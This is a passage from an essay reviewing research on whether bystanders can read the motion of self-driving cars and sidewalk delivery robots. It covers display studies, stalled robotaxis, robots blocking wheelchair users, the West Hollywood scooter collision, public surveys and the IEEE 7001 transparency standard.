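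Lee and Domeyer also cite an observation by Mohammad and colleagues (2024) that may explain much of the disagreement. Researchers who told participants about automated vehicles beforehand tended to find that people treated them differently, while those who didn't often found no difference. Large stickers on the door may have a similar effect. As robotaxis become familiar, more people will recognise them without being told, and their response will depend on what they have heard about how such cars behave.

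People may also discover the disguise. Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute sent a van with a hidden driver around Arlington, Virginia. According to IBTimes UK, the van became well known on local social media, and then a television journalist found the driver. Anyone who had read the story would no longer have been a naive participant.

### Displays on a busy street

In the simulator experiments, displays usually helped people who met one car at a time. Tests in real traffic have been less encouraging. The light strip that Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tested in a busy urban area often went unnoticed, although participants thought they would pay more attention once they were used to it. In a hidden-driver study by Shutko and colleagues (2018), which de Winter and Dodou also summarise, pedestrians looked at the vehicle no more often when it had a display.

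Counting glances is a limited test, because a pedestrian may look at a car just as often when it has a display but learn more from each look. However, Cefkin's participants said they hadn't noticed the lights, so they can't have learned much from them.

The setting probably explains much of the gap between street and simulator results. Participants wearing a headset have fewer distractions, and they may have read an explanation of the light and seen it a dozen times. A pedestrian on the street may see it only once, in whatever daylight there is, without being told what it means.

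Pedestrians also have less use for the display on a real street. Someone who is happy to cross because the car has already slowed enough has no reason to look for more information. In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, the display was most useful before the car began to brake, but many pedestrians on a real street don't decide whether to cross until after that.

When few pedestrians notice a display, a street study can also find no effect even though the display helps those who do. Suppose a display lets anyone who notices it start crossing 1.1 seconds sooner, and one pedestrian in five notices it. The average gain is then about 0.2 seconds, which a researcher could easily miss because crossing times vary by several seconds.

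Large and colleagues got a more favourable result when they compared three displays with no display, using a car with a hidden driver. One display showed a human face, one used a car motif, and one had abstract shapes that only hinted at human features. They filmed 520 pedestrians and surveyed 64. The face attracted significantly more and longer glances, and people liked it best. The face and the car motif got the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust, and the abstract display got the lowest.

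So people on a real road will look at a display if it is striking enough. This may not be desirable, because a face that holds a pedestrian's gaze keeps it off the rest of the traffic. Many also said they still relied on the vehicle's movement. The three displays differed in hardware, position and how human they looked, so the study can't show that the face itself made the difference.

People who encounter automated or seemingly automated vehicles on real roads tend to say they approve of displays. In Wintersberger and colleagues' collection, Loew and colleagues tested three displays on a vehicle with a hidden driver at a real crossing, and participants rated all three positively for acceptance and perceived safety. Forke and colleagues (2021) questioned 30 people who had met an automated shuttle that signalled its intention and showed that it was aware of others. Seventeen called such communication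 necessary, eight helpful and five unnecessary. But 14 of the 30 said it made no difference to how well they could understand or predict the shuttle, including at least nine who called it necessary or helpful.

The longest of these trials put front brake lights on 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months (Monzel and colleagues, 2021, also in de Winter and Dodou's review). Staff had time to learn what the light meant, and the 197 who responded were moderately positive, reporting good experiences with it more often than bad ones (means of 3.35 and 1.99 on a scale from 1, never, to 5, very often). However, airport staff meet the same vehicles every day, unlike most passers-by.

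### Cars that stop and wait

A car with a hidden driver can look driverless, but the driver still has a human sense of timing, which deployed self-driving cars lack. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises the results.

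In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. A car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, it moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is self-driving.

The family read each of the car's movements sensibly. A car that slows and stops beside people at the kerb is normally letting them cross, and 11 seconds would convince almost anyone. The car braked early and clearly, but its braking did not reliably indicate what it would do next. More visible braking would have made things worse because the family would have stepped out sooner.

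*Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem from the same research, in which self-driving cars seem to wait for another car and then start moving just as the other car does. The other driver can't tell whether the automated car has stopped for her or for some other reason.

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States, where many junctions have stop signs on all four sides and drivers go roughly in order of arrival. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the cars drive up, stop and take a very long time to decide. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car, and both stop again.

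A delay could produce this. Suppose the automated car arrived first and a human driver is waiting for it to go. After two seconds she takes the pause as a signal that it is letting her through, although the car's designers didn't intend it as one. If the car's software also needs two seconds to decide, they both start at once. Both then brake, and if neither changes how long it waits, the same thing happens again. Two people who meet in a corridor can get stuck in a similar way, by repeatedly choosing the same side rather than the same moment.

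A car can also confuse people by not slowing enough. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examines 23 cases of pedestrians hesitating in front of left-turning vehicles, nine of them automated and 14 ordinary. The automated cars kept a steadier speed, and several pedestrians began slowing down as one of these cars entered the junction, although it did nothing sudden. They may have taken the lack of visible braking to mean that the car wouldn't yield. A smooth turn can be predictable without being legible. The data contained fewer automated cars than ordinary ones, so these counts can't show which kind causes more hesitation per encounter.

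YouTube footage can't show how often these incidents happen either. Enthusiasts probably upload strange moments more readily than dull ones, and the researchers then looked for moments when something went wrong. But video lets anyone follow a misunderstanding second by second, including what each person got right.

### When stopping is the wrong signal

Automated cars often stop when they can't work out what to do. In an article for The Conversation, *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, researchers argue that stopping in the middle of the road isn't always safe and can cause bigger problems. More recent cases suggest that the problem has persisted beyond early software. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites a December 2025 Associated Press report of Waymo robotaxis blocking roads during a power cut in San Francisco, and a 2025 local television report of police officers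 moving Waymo cars that had pulled over in severe weather.

A stationary car with nobody in it is very hard to interpret. It could be giving way, waiting for a passenger or stuck, and a person who wants to get past needs to know which. A display is easier to justify here than at an ordinary crossing, because a stationary car can't show what it will do through its motion. A message that the car was stuck would at least keep people from waiting for it to move.

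Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed automated shuttle buses while riding them, objects to treating a stop as neutral. She told Stockholm University that there is no "time-out mode" among people. Drivers and pedestrians are often short of time, and a bus that stops in front of them for no obvious reason frustrates them, even if stopping is technically safest. She suggests that a car should notice when people are making room for it and accelerate quickly.

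Clarity is one reason for a car to drive more assertively. A car that sets off at 1.5 m/s² has moved 0.75 m after one second, far enough for most people nearby to see that it is going. At 0.5 m/s², it has moved only 0.25 m after one second and takes 1.7 seconds to cover 0.75 m. Somebody who sees it creep forward may reasonably think that it will or might stop again.

But quick starts are only an improvement if the software has interpreted the situation correctly. A wave from the kerb can mean "go ahead", but it can also be a greeting to somebody across the road. If the software misclassifies a greeting as permission, a quick start gives a pedestrian who is stepping out less time to get back. A car accelerating at 1.5 m/s² reaches 5.4 km/h after one second, compared with 1.8 km/h for the car that creeps. Assertive driving can also teach people to get out of the way, which would improve traffic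 flow but leave pedestrians worse off. Researchers would have to count how often pedestrians stopped or stepped back, as well as how long the cars waited, to tell whether assertive driving had made the cars easier to read.

### What crash records can show

If other road users can't tell what automated cars are going to do, one might expect more collisions, especially drivers hitting them from behind. An early figure from Google's June 2015 accident report seems to fit this. Its self-driving test cars had suffered five minor accidents in 200,000 miles, a rate nearly ten times the US national average for minor crashes that damage only property. Rothenbücher and colleagues, who cite the report, took this as an early indication that unusual driving may cause minor accidents even when the automated car follows the law and isn't at fault.

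The figure is far too old to describe today's robotaxis, but it illustrates what such comparisons can and can't show. With five accidents, the true rate could plausibly be as low as a third of the observed rate. That would still be about three times the average, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Differences in reporting are a more serious problem. A company testing cars on public roads may record every scrape, while two ordinary drivers who bump at a junction may leave without reporting it. If official figures missed 60% of such bumps, the true human rate would be two and a half times the official one, and the gap would shrink from tenfold to fourfold. Test cars may also drive mostly on busy town streets, where minor collisions are more common per mile than the US average.

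The share of an automated car's crashes in which it is hit from behind can also mislead, because it rises when the car avoids other kinds of crash. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them. An automated car that is hit from behind just as often but avoids six of the other seven crashes has four crashes per million miles, and the share rises from 30% to 75%. Only the rate of rear-end hits per mile, compared with that of human drivers on the same roads, could suggest that drivers behind the automated car have more trouble.

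Even a higher rate of being hit from behind wouldn't show that automated cars brake unpredictably. Suppose a driver is following one at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, or about 14 m. If the car brakes hard and she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she covers about 21 m before she starts braking, so she will hit it even if she then brakes equally hard. If the car braked for a child, it was right to brake and she was following too closely, but if it braked for a plastic bag, the braking was needless and she could hardly have predicted it. A record that lists only "hit from behind" doesn't distinguish these cases.

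To blame a rear-end crash on the car's unpredictability, an investigator would need to know how hard it braked, why, and whether the driver behind could see the reason. If the driver couldn't, a rear signal might help. De Winter and Dodou quote an example from the 2018 ISO document in which an automated vehicle approaching a crosswalk signals to the car behind that people are crossing.

A low crash rate is equally weak evidence of legibility. A car that brakes for everyone can be very safe even if the people around it can't tell what it will do, and people who find it hard to read may give it more room. The family at the kerb were confused for 11 seconds and jumped back onto the pavement, but this would not count as a crash because nobody was hurt.

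## Street observation: delivery robots on pavements

A misunderstanding with a delivery robot is less likely to kill someone than one with a car, because the robot is lighter and slower. But the robot shares pavements, which have no lanes and are often narrow, with people who may have no other route. Like the self-driving cars in the previous section, it usually stops when its software can't work out what to do.

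Researchers have mostly studied these robots by watching them operate. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed a pilot that the city of Pittsburgh ran from June to December 2021. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied passers-by who helped robots stuck in the snow. The table also includes an airport study of cleaning robots, which encounter strangers in a similar way.

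| Study | Place | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | Pittsburgh | 25 hours in 16 sessions, 8 short interviews |
| Dobrosovestnova and colleagues | Tallinn | 4 days, plus online content |
| Pelikan and colleagues | Milton Keynes and Northampton | About 12 hours of video over 3 days |
| *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* | Two districts of Seoul | A week in each |
| *Walking with Robots* | A large European airport | 6 hours of video |

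These studies describe selected encounters closely, without counting them. For the airport study, the researchers picked out 40 noteworthy moments, both smooth ones and failures, and transcribed 22. The Seoul findings are partial because the paper's main purpose is to explain a fieldwork method.

Babel and colleagues (2022) counted people's reactions to a large cleaning robot at a train station. Most people noticed it, about a third ignored it, and one in four changed pace or direction to get out of its way. Some of that last group may only have been keeping their distance, so the count doesn't show how many had to move.

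### Making room

The delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton weigh about 35 kg and come up to an adult's knee. People paid the robots little attention, but Pelikan and colleagues found that pedestrians often made room for them. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamppost, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way.

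A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside for a robot, then had to wait when it slowed down, perhaps because the gap was narrow. The cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a small kick, which an incident report might list as abuse without mentioning the wait. People also make room for each other, but the person passing would normally hurry.

In Seoul, the robots had been running for more than a year, so novelty is less likely to explain how people behaved. Pedestrians consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside first. The robots sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice: "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." The recording doesn't indicate which side the robot will pass on, so the pedestrian still has to guess where to step.

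One of the Seoul districts gets about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. Many of them walked fast while using their phones and didn't look down, and the researchers saw near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps. An early swerve, like those tested in hallways, can't help somebody who hasn't seen the robot.

### What a stationary robot might be doing

A stationary robot is as hard to interpret as a stationary car. It could have stopped for several reasons, and each calls for a different response:

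| Why it has stopped | What it will do next | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| It is giving way | Wait until the person has passed | Walk on |
| It is waiting to cross the road | Cross when the light changes | Leave it room, or press the button |
| It has reached its customer | Stay until the customer has unloaded it | Go round it |
| It is stuck | Nothing | Free it or go round it |
| Its software is looking for another path | Set off, perhaps in a new direction | Keep clear |

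*Walking with Robots* describes a couple, and a mother with a child, crossing an airport hall when a cleaning robot stopped directly in their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way in time. They stopped too, waited a few seconds and then walked round it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other. The robot had not stopped to give way to them, and just then it started again towards the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along to get past.

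People can also mistake a robot's stop for a request to be let through. According to IoT World Today's *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene*, a robot in Los Angeles halted at police tape near a high school after a suspected shooting. A bystander lifted the tape, and the robot drove across the road towards a group of officers. The bystander presumably thought the robot needed to get through, when it should have stayed where it was.

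A sudden stop gives people little time to interpret it. In one of Pelikan and colleagues' videos, a pedestrian is walking behind a robot when it brakes at some markings on the ground, hard enough to lift its back wheels. The pedestrian nearly runs into it and throws out an arm for balance. No obstacle was visible, and the researchers say similar incidents happened many times, including to them. If a robot stops instantly, someone walking 1 m behind it at 1.4 m/s reaches it 0.7 seconds later, barely enough time to react.

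### Blocking the only way through

One of the Seoul robots is 55 cm wide. If it stops in the middle of a 1.5 m pavement, it leaves 47.5 cm on each side. Most adults can squeeze past sideways, but a wheelchair 65 cm wide can't get through. If the robot stops against the wall, it leaves 95 cm, which is enough for the wheelchair. Where a robot stops can therefore matter more than how clearly it shows that it is stopping.

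*Accessibility for Whom?* (2025), a survey of people who use mobility aids, found that only 6% of motorised wheelchair users thought they could get past a bicycle parked in the middle of the pavement. Unlike the bicycle, a robot will usually move eventually, but a wheelchair user who can't tell whether it is stuck must choose between waiting and going back to the last kerb ramp.

Kerb ramps are a problem because robots and wheelchair users both need them. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) quotes a Fast Company report that the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship robots after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that one was partly blocking a ramp. Someone on foot can step onto the kerb beside the ramp, but a wheelchair user who has already started to cross may have to stay in the road until the robot moves, even if she knows why it is waiting.

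Robots and wheelchair users depend on the same smooth stretches of pavement. A study of delivery robot pilot schemes in four US places, reported by Streetsblog USA (2022), found that broken pavements and speeding drivers hinder robots much as they hinder pedestrians. In much of one Pittsburgh neighbourhood, the pavements were too cracked or cluttered for the robots to use. If companies avoid such streets, their robots will be concentrated on the routes that wheelchair users need most.

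Weinberg and colleagues talked to a woman in a wheelchair who had met a robot on a pedestrian crossing. She rated it 5 out of 5 for safety because, she said, it stops and doesn't move again until the person has moved. This simple rule made the robot predictable to her. She had space to go round it on the crossing, but on a narrow pavement the same rule could cause a deadlock, because the robot would wait for her to move and she couldn't get past it.

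There is little other evidence from the pilot about disabled people, whom the researchers rarely saw near the robots. Many of the robots' routes were on wide or quiet pavements. At public meetings, members of the local task force on disabilities objected that the city allowed up to an hour to move an electric scooter blocking the pavement. Weinberg and colleagues apply the objection to robots too.

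Crowds can turn an open floor into a narrow route within minutes. At the airport, a robot was sweeping near an empty gate when passengers began to come off a plane. The robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley in front of the gate, and passengers had to walk round the robot until a cleaning supervisor drove it away by hand.

### Freeing stuck robots

In Pittsburgh, a woman saw a robot with a front wheel caught beside the pavement and studied it for about a minute before lifting it out. A construction worker raised a vacuum tube so that a robot could drive underneath. Other people recognised that a robot was stuck and left it there, and one man photographed his dog with it.

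Near the end of the pilot, stuck robots sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman talking on her phone walked straight over to one, read the screen and pushed the robot out of a grate with her foot. Weinberg and colleagues suggest that people may take a siren as a warning to stay away, and that written words were clearer. They base this on only a handful of episodes, but the argument for putting a display on a stuck car also applies to a stuck robot.

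In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues concluded that help from passers-by is a reasonable way to get robots out of difficulties, but they raised ethical concerns about a commercial service that depends on it. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes police officers stopping traffic for a robot that had just freed itself from the snow.

Some designers now plan for this help. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) suggests that it may become a basis for fitting robots into public life, and *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes that robots ask for it playfully. Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth (2023), in *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care*, ask whether such help is unpaid work or an act of care. It can be both, as it was for the woman who lifted the robot out. She smiled as she walked on, but she had also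 done a job the company sometimes had to send an employee to do.

### Children, older people and blind people

A robot that stops can attract children, who then keep it from leaving. In Pittsburgh, a robot stopped less than a metre from a mother and four children. The smallest asked, "Why did it stop?!" The children gathered round it and stayed for about a minute, although their mother told them to keep walking. The robot had probably stopped because they were close, and it couldn't continue while they stood in front of it. On another day, two boys pushed a stationary robot about 60 cm and then blocked a second one until an employee came over.

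The robots' screens showed shapes like eyes, which may have encouraged the children. Dogs reacted to the robots too. One woman stepped into the road to keep her two barking dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve round her. A log of the robot's own movements could easily omit both events.

Older people appear in these studies mainly as onlookers, so the risks to them are largely inferred. Sudden braking is probably the most serious risk. Someone who reacts slowly needs to follow farther behind the robot, and someone with poor balance may fall where the pedestrian in the English video only had to throw out an arm.

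There is even less evidence about blind people. Someone who can't see the robot learns nothing from its path, lights or screen, and may discover a silent, stationary robot only when her cane hits it. With the recorded voice in Seoul, she would at least know that something was there, but not where to step. The car horn could make her think a car was on the pavement. A sound that changed when the robot stopped or pulled over might help more, though it wouldn't help a deaf pedestrian.

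### The collision in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he tried to pass a Serve Robotics delivery robot. In ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), he says the robot kept blocking him. When he got past, it cut him off and stopped. His scooter hit the robot, which then backed into him.

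Chaney filmed the encounter. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) also describes the robot repeatedly swerving into his path before it braked. Landymore's *Delivery Robot Torments Disabled Man* adds that it stopped at random and took up half the pavement.

Serve told Inside Edition that the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way" (*Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash*, 2025). According to secondary reports from Soap Central and Particle.news, the company denied that the robot reversed (*Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*). Particle.news reported Serve's explanation that the robot had misread what Chaney was going to do and then stopped as a fail-safe. The company promised technical improvements and an accessibility council to hear from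 disabled people.

If Serve's account is right, the robot was trying to give way when it blocked him. A sign reading "giving way" would have been accurate but would not have cleared his path. The robot needed to predict better where he was going, or to stop somewhere that left him room.

A warning before the stop might still have prevented the contact. A scooter at 6 km/h covers 1 m in 0.6 seconds, so Chaney would have had to start braking almost as soon as the robot did. He said he would have fallen if he had been on crutches.

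### Unclear signals and bad plans

One way to separate these failures is to ask what would have happened if the person had known exactly what the robot was about to do.

| Encounter | If the person had known | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot brakes in front of a pedestrian | She could have hung back | Signal, perhaps after a false detection |
| Airport robot stops, then restarts | The mother could have let it go first | Signal and planning |
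| Robot halts on a kerb ramp | The student still couldn't have used the whole ramp | Planning |
| Robot can't get past a vacuum tube | Someone could have lifted the tube sooner | Planning, then signal |
| Robot cuts off a mobility scooter | Chaney could have braked, but would still have been blocked | Prediction and planning |

In another airport case, a robot drove towards a gap in a café queue. The customers moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and turned its steering wheel from side to side, then went round the queue, and one of them had to move again. A clear signal would have spared them the first move, but it would have been better for the robot to avoid the queue altogether, which required software that recognised the customers as a queue.

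Legible motion would help most in the first two cases. In the others, people mainly needed the robot to be somewhere else or to get past an obstacle on its own. A company that treats all of these as communication problems may add lights to robots that are in the wrong place.

### How to measure the effort of bystanders

In 25 hours of observation, Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near-collisions, which they attribute to quiet pavements and the robot's tendency to stop. The pilot's own records include a collision with a seated café customer. As with automated cars, an absence of collisions proves little, because people can avoid even a robot that does not respond to them. Vroon and colleagues, whose work Weinberg and colleagues summarise, staged this situation in Delft with a remotely controlled robot. The robot tended to cause conflicts in which people had to move, but they generally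 adapted fairly well.

So the robots in these videos ran smoothly at least partly because people made an effort to accommodate them. None of the studies measures how much this effort helped, because none compares the same robot with and without people making room for it.

*Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) lists pedestrian traffic among the causes of robot delays and describes a way to plan routes that copes with variable travel times. To find out whether the robot saves time by delaying pedestrians, researchers would also have to measure those delays.

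Gehrke, Russo and Smaglik, in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, studied safety and comfort around robots on a US university campus. One of their measures was post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. They found that many encounters could easily have ended in a collision, and that pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid one. Post-encroachment time alone would miss some of this effort, because a pedestrian who stops well back and waits three seconds for the robot produces a long gap by waiting. The team also recorded swerving and stopping, which shows who acted to avoid a collision.

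Marohn recorded similar adjustments in West Hollywood, but made only 25 observations. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) proposes using robots' records of stops, speed and pedestrian behaviour to study a city's walkability. The same records could add to these observations by showing how often people stop or step into the road for a robot, although they would miss anyone who had crossed the street earlier to avoid it.

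Averages would also hide the worst cases. If a robot passes 60 people on a delivery and delays 59 of them by one second each, but delays a wheelchair user by four minutes because she has to go back to the last kerb ramp, the average delay is about five seconds. It would be more useful for a city to know how long the longest delays were, who experienced them, and how often passers-by or staff had to free a robot.

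A trial could run two versions of a robot on the same route, one that stops where it is and one that pulls over to the wall first. If the second took longer to deliver but fewer people had to step into the road, the first would have been saving time by making pedestrians go around it.

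## Surveys and arguments: what bystanders want and what they are owed

Street observation shows how people get past a robot, but not whether they think the arrangement is fair. Someone who squeezes past a delivery robot without complaining may not mind it, or may see no point in complaining. Researchers can use surveys to find out what she wants, but deciding what the delivery company owes her also requires a moral argument.

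### Should people be able to tell that a car is driving itself?

Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 4,860 people in the UK in late 2021. They asked people, as citizens, how they wanted the roads to work. This put them closer to a bystander's position than most earlier surveys did, which had treated people as possible customers for self-driving vehicles. In early 2022, the team put nearly the same questions to 1,890 people in the United States.

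They also gave a shorter version to 80 people whom they loosely call experts. Of these, 37 were developing the technology, and the rest included social scientists, regulation specialists and interested observers. The table shows the share of each group that agreed with a statement or preferred it to its opposite.

| Statement | UK public | US public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself | 86% | 79% | 46% |
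| Companies must be able to explain what their vehicles did | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| The vehicles need to understand people's intentions at crossings, rather than just be safe | 70% | 61% | 52% |
| Pedestrians would want to communicate with them as they do with drivers | 51% | 47% | 42% |

The British public and the experts are 40 percentage points apart on identification, but only 9 to 18 points apart on the other statements. So the experts seem to object specifically to identification rather than to transparency in general.

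The reports on the two public surveys also state that 61% of the experts rejected the identification statement, which is impossible if 46% agreed with it. The 61% is probably a mistake, because *Debate worth having*, a blog post about the survey by the mapping company HERE, reports that nearly half of the experts were in favour and almost a third were against.

The sample of 80 experts is small and unusual. Tennant and colleagues invited 48 of them directly and found the other 32 through Reddit. Almost 90% were men, and the experts were about as enthusiastic about self-driving vehicles in general as the most technologically optimistic tenth of men in the public samples. The gap may therefore reflect the views of optimistic men more than any special knowledge. Comparing the experts with those men on the identification question would help separate these explanations.

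### What the answers can and can't show

The surveys are good evidence that many people want self-driving cars to be identifiable. The respondents came from a survey company's panels, and Tennant and colleagues warn against simply generalising to the whole population. But the panels would have to be extremely unrepresentative for 86% of respondents to agree with a view that only a minority of the population holds.

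They are weaker evidence of how much people want it, because respondents could agree without giving anything up. In the UK, 86% also agreed that self-driving vehicles must follow the same rules as everyone else, and 77% wanted them to drive more cautiously than humans. These figures don't show whether the same people would accept a more expensive taxi or a slower journey in exchange. Respondents didn't agree with everything, though, since only 17% said the vehicles should be allowed to break the rules in some situations.

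The identification question also didn't ask for reasons. When respondents described in their own words what self-driving vehicles brought to mind, and why the technology should or shouldn't be developed, they tended to write about safety. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US*, a paper on these answers, found that the answers expressed concerns more often than hopes. If labels turn out to make no difference to safety, someone who wants them only for safety should drop the demand, but someone who wants to know what she is dealing with would still want them.

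The statement about understanding people's intentions comes closest to separating these motives, because the alternative was that the vehicles needn't understand people as long as they are safe. But it concerns whether the car understands the pedestrian, not whether the pedestrian understands the car, and some respondents may have doubted that a car could be safe without understanding people. A better question would describe two equally safe and equally quick cars, one easier to read than the other, and ask how much longer a journey people would accept to have the easier one on their street.

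Most respondents also had to imagine the encounter. Ipsos' *Driverless Futures?* (2019), an earlier publication with the same title, raised the problem of asking the public about a technology that doesn't exist yet. By 2022 self-driving cars existed in the Phoenix area, where 152 of the US respondents lived. Even there, just over half hadn't heard of the local services or hadn't seen them, and only three had used one. People who have never encountered a self-driving car can say which rule they favour, but they can't know whether they would notice a label or feel calmer for seeing it. The surveys are also nearly five years old, and robotaxis have since become much more familiar in some cities.

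### The case for understandability as a value of its own

One argument is that pedestrians never agreed to share the pavement with delivery robots. They never agreed to share it with each other either, but they impose roughly the same small risks on one another, and all of them benefit from being able to walk there. A delivery company imposes risk and effort on people who may get nothing in return. More than 70% of respondents in both countries thought the companies developing self-driving vehicles would benefit most from them.

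Taken strictly, though, this argument implies a need for permission rather than clarity. At least 66% of the British respondents and 60% of the Americans said that self-driving vehicles should be introduced only if a clear majority of the public supports them. Of the experts involved in developing the technology, 69% disagreed. Even a majority vote would not mean that each pedestrian had agreed.

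HERE lists informed consent as an advantage of labelling test vehicles, but this overstates what a label does. It informs pedestrians, who still can't refuse except by leaving the street. A robot that shows early where it is going at least lets them avoid it if there is another route.

Bystanders also bear risk and effort. For example, researchers have seen them step aside for robots on pavements. Where legibility reduces that risk or effort, this is a reason to make robots legible. If a robot kept to the wall and waited for everyone, the company would have little further reason, by this argument, to show where the robot was going.

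The argument that depends most directly on understanding a robot is that a pedestrian has to anticipate what is around her to plan her own route and pace. If she can't tell what the robot will do, her next few steps depend on a decision she can't see. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* treats human autonomy as an important value in itself, alongside safety, justice and responsibility. Applied to the pavement, this would mean that she should be able to decide for herself how to deal with the robot, which she can't do if she learns which side it will pass on only as it passes.

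The opposing view is that legibility matters only because it makes encounters safer and quicker. Some technologists interviewed for Driverless Futures argued similarly that a good enough safety record should remove the need for full explainability. In practice, this view helps designers decide when a robot's motion is legible enough. If a wider swerve wouldn't prevent more collisions or save more time, the robot shouldn't make it. Anyone who values legibility for its own sake still has to decide how many seconds to give up for it.

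### A robot that never hits anyone and is never late

Suppose a hospital robot passes 200 people a day in the corridors. It has never touched anyone and always arrives on time, but nobody can tell which side it will pass on.

If a delivery robot passes 200 people a day and each stops for two seconds to let it go by, they lose nearly seven minutes between them. A company that measures only collisions and its own delivery times won't see this lost time. Leaving it out is a mistake even for someone who cares only about safety and efficiency, because there is no good reason to count the robot's time and ignore everyone else's.

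Now suppose the robot always moves aside at the last moment, so nobody has to slow down, but each person spends a second or two wondering whether it will. There is no longer any reason to complain about safety or efficiency, but someone can still object that it is bad to make 200 people uneasy every day. This objection treats legibility as a means to peace of mind and doesn't require the claim that understanding is valuable in itself.

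After a year, the staff may no longer wonder which side the robot will pass them on. They still can't predict it, but they walk straight ahead because they know the robot will go around them. That is all they need to know to plan their own movements, so the planning argument gives little reason to object to the robot's behavior. A new visitor doesn't know this, so she may find the robot unsettling even if the staff find it acceptable.

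A case that better supports the intrinsic view is a robot whose software has learned to nudge people aside by drifting towards them too gradually for them to notice. They lose no time and never worry. Many people would probably still object if they found out, because the company had been steering them without their knowledge. If that objection is sound, being able to understand a machine has value beyond the time and worry it saves. But this is an intuition about an unusual case, and some people won't share it.

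For most robots, the wider version of the instrumental view, which includes bystanders' lost time and worry, is enough to justify making them legible. The narrow version covers only the robot's collisions and delivery times.

### Bystanders in IEEE 7001

At least one engineering standard, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), includes bystanders among the people to whom autonomous systems should be transparent. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft standard, lists five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The draft defines separate levels of transparency for each group, so a robot that is fully transparent to its owner may still score poorly for bystanders.

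The paper's reasons for transparency apply less clearly to bystanders. It argues that people need transparency to find out why a system went wrong, that users need to understand the system, and that accountability is impossible without transparency. Only the second reason is about understanding a machine that is working properly, and it mentions users. A bystander could appeal to the other two after an accident, but they don't give her a reason to expect clear motion beforehand.

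IEEE published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that the standard's levels are measurable and that assessors can check them objectively. According to *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, transparency under the standard means giving people relevant and understandable information about the causes of a system's actions, decisions or behaviour. The paper's experiment followed the specifications for non-expert users, the public and bystanders by having the robot give more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room.

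This differs from legibility, which concerns what the robot will do next. A sign saying that a robot delivers medicine and stops when its sensors detect an obstacle explains why it behaves as it does, but doesn't help a visitor decide whether to step left or right.

### Scoring legibility separately

As mentioned at the start, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, by Francis and colleagues, treats legibility as a principle in its own right. The hospital robot shows why a separate score is useful:

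| Measure | People stop for it | People wonder about it | People ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed without contact | All | All | All |
| Robot's travel time | On time | On time | On time |
| Time lost by bystanders | 400 s a day | None | None |
| Comfort | Probably low | Low | High |
| Correct guesses of passing side | About half | About half | About half |

The usual measures, success rate and travel time, don't distinguish these three situations. Legibility alone doesn't either, because people can do no better than guess in all of them. A low legibility score shows that people can't read the robot, and the other scores help show whether this harms them.

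A comfort score can't replace a legibility score. In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) had 25 people meet an automated vehicle in a virtual pedestrian zone. The vehicle signalled that it was stopping with a pulsing cyan light band. Three further designs added either a glow over its body, waves of light projected onto the ground, or paving tiles that lit up as it moved. These additions affected how reassured people felt, although the basic message was the same. People who felt safer also tended to find the display more attractive. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, but a company could plausibly raise its comfort score by making the light prettier without giving pedestrians any more information.

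To measure legibility, researchers could stop the encounter when the robot is 3 m away and ask people which side it will pass on and how sure they are. This is better than relying on the robot's own observer model. Researchers should ask people meeting the robot for the first time as well as those who work with it.

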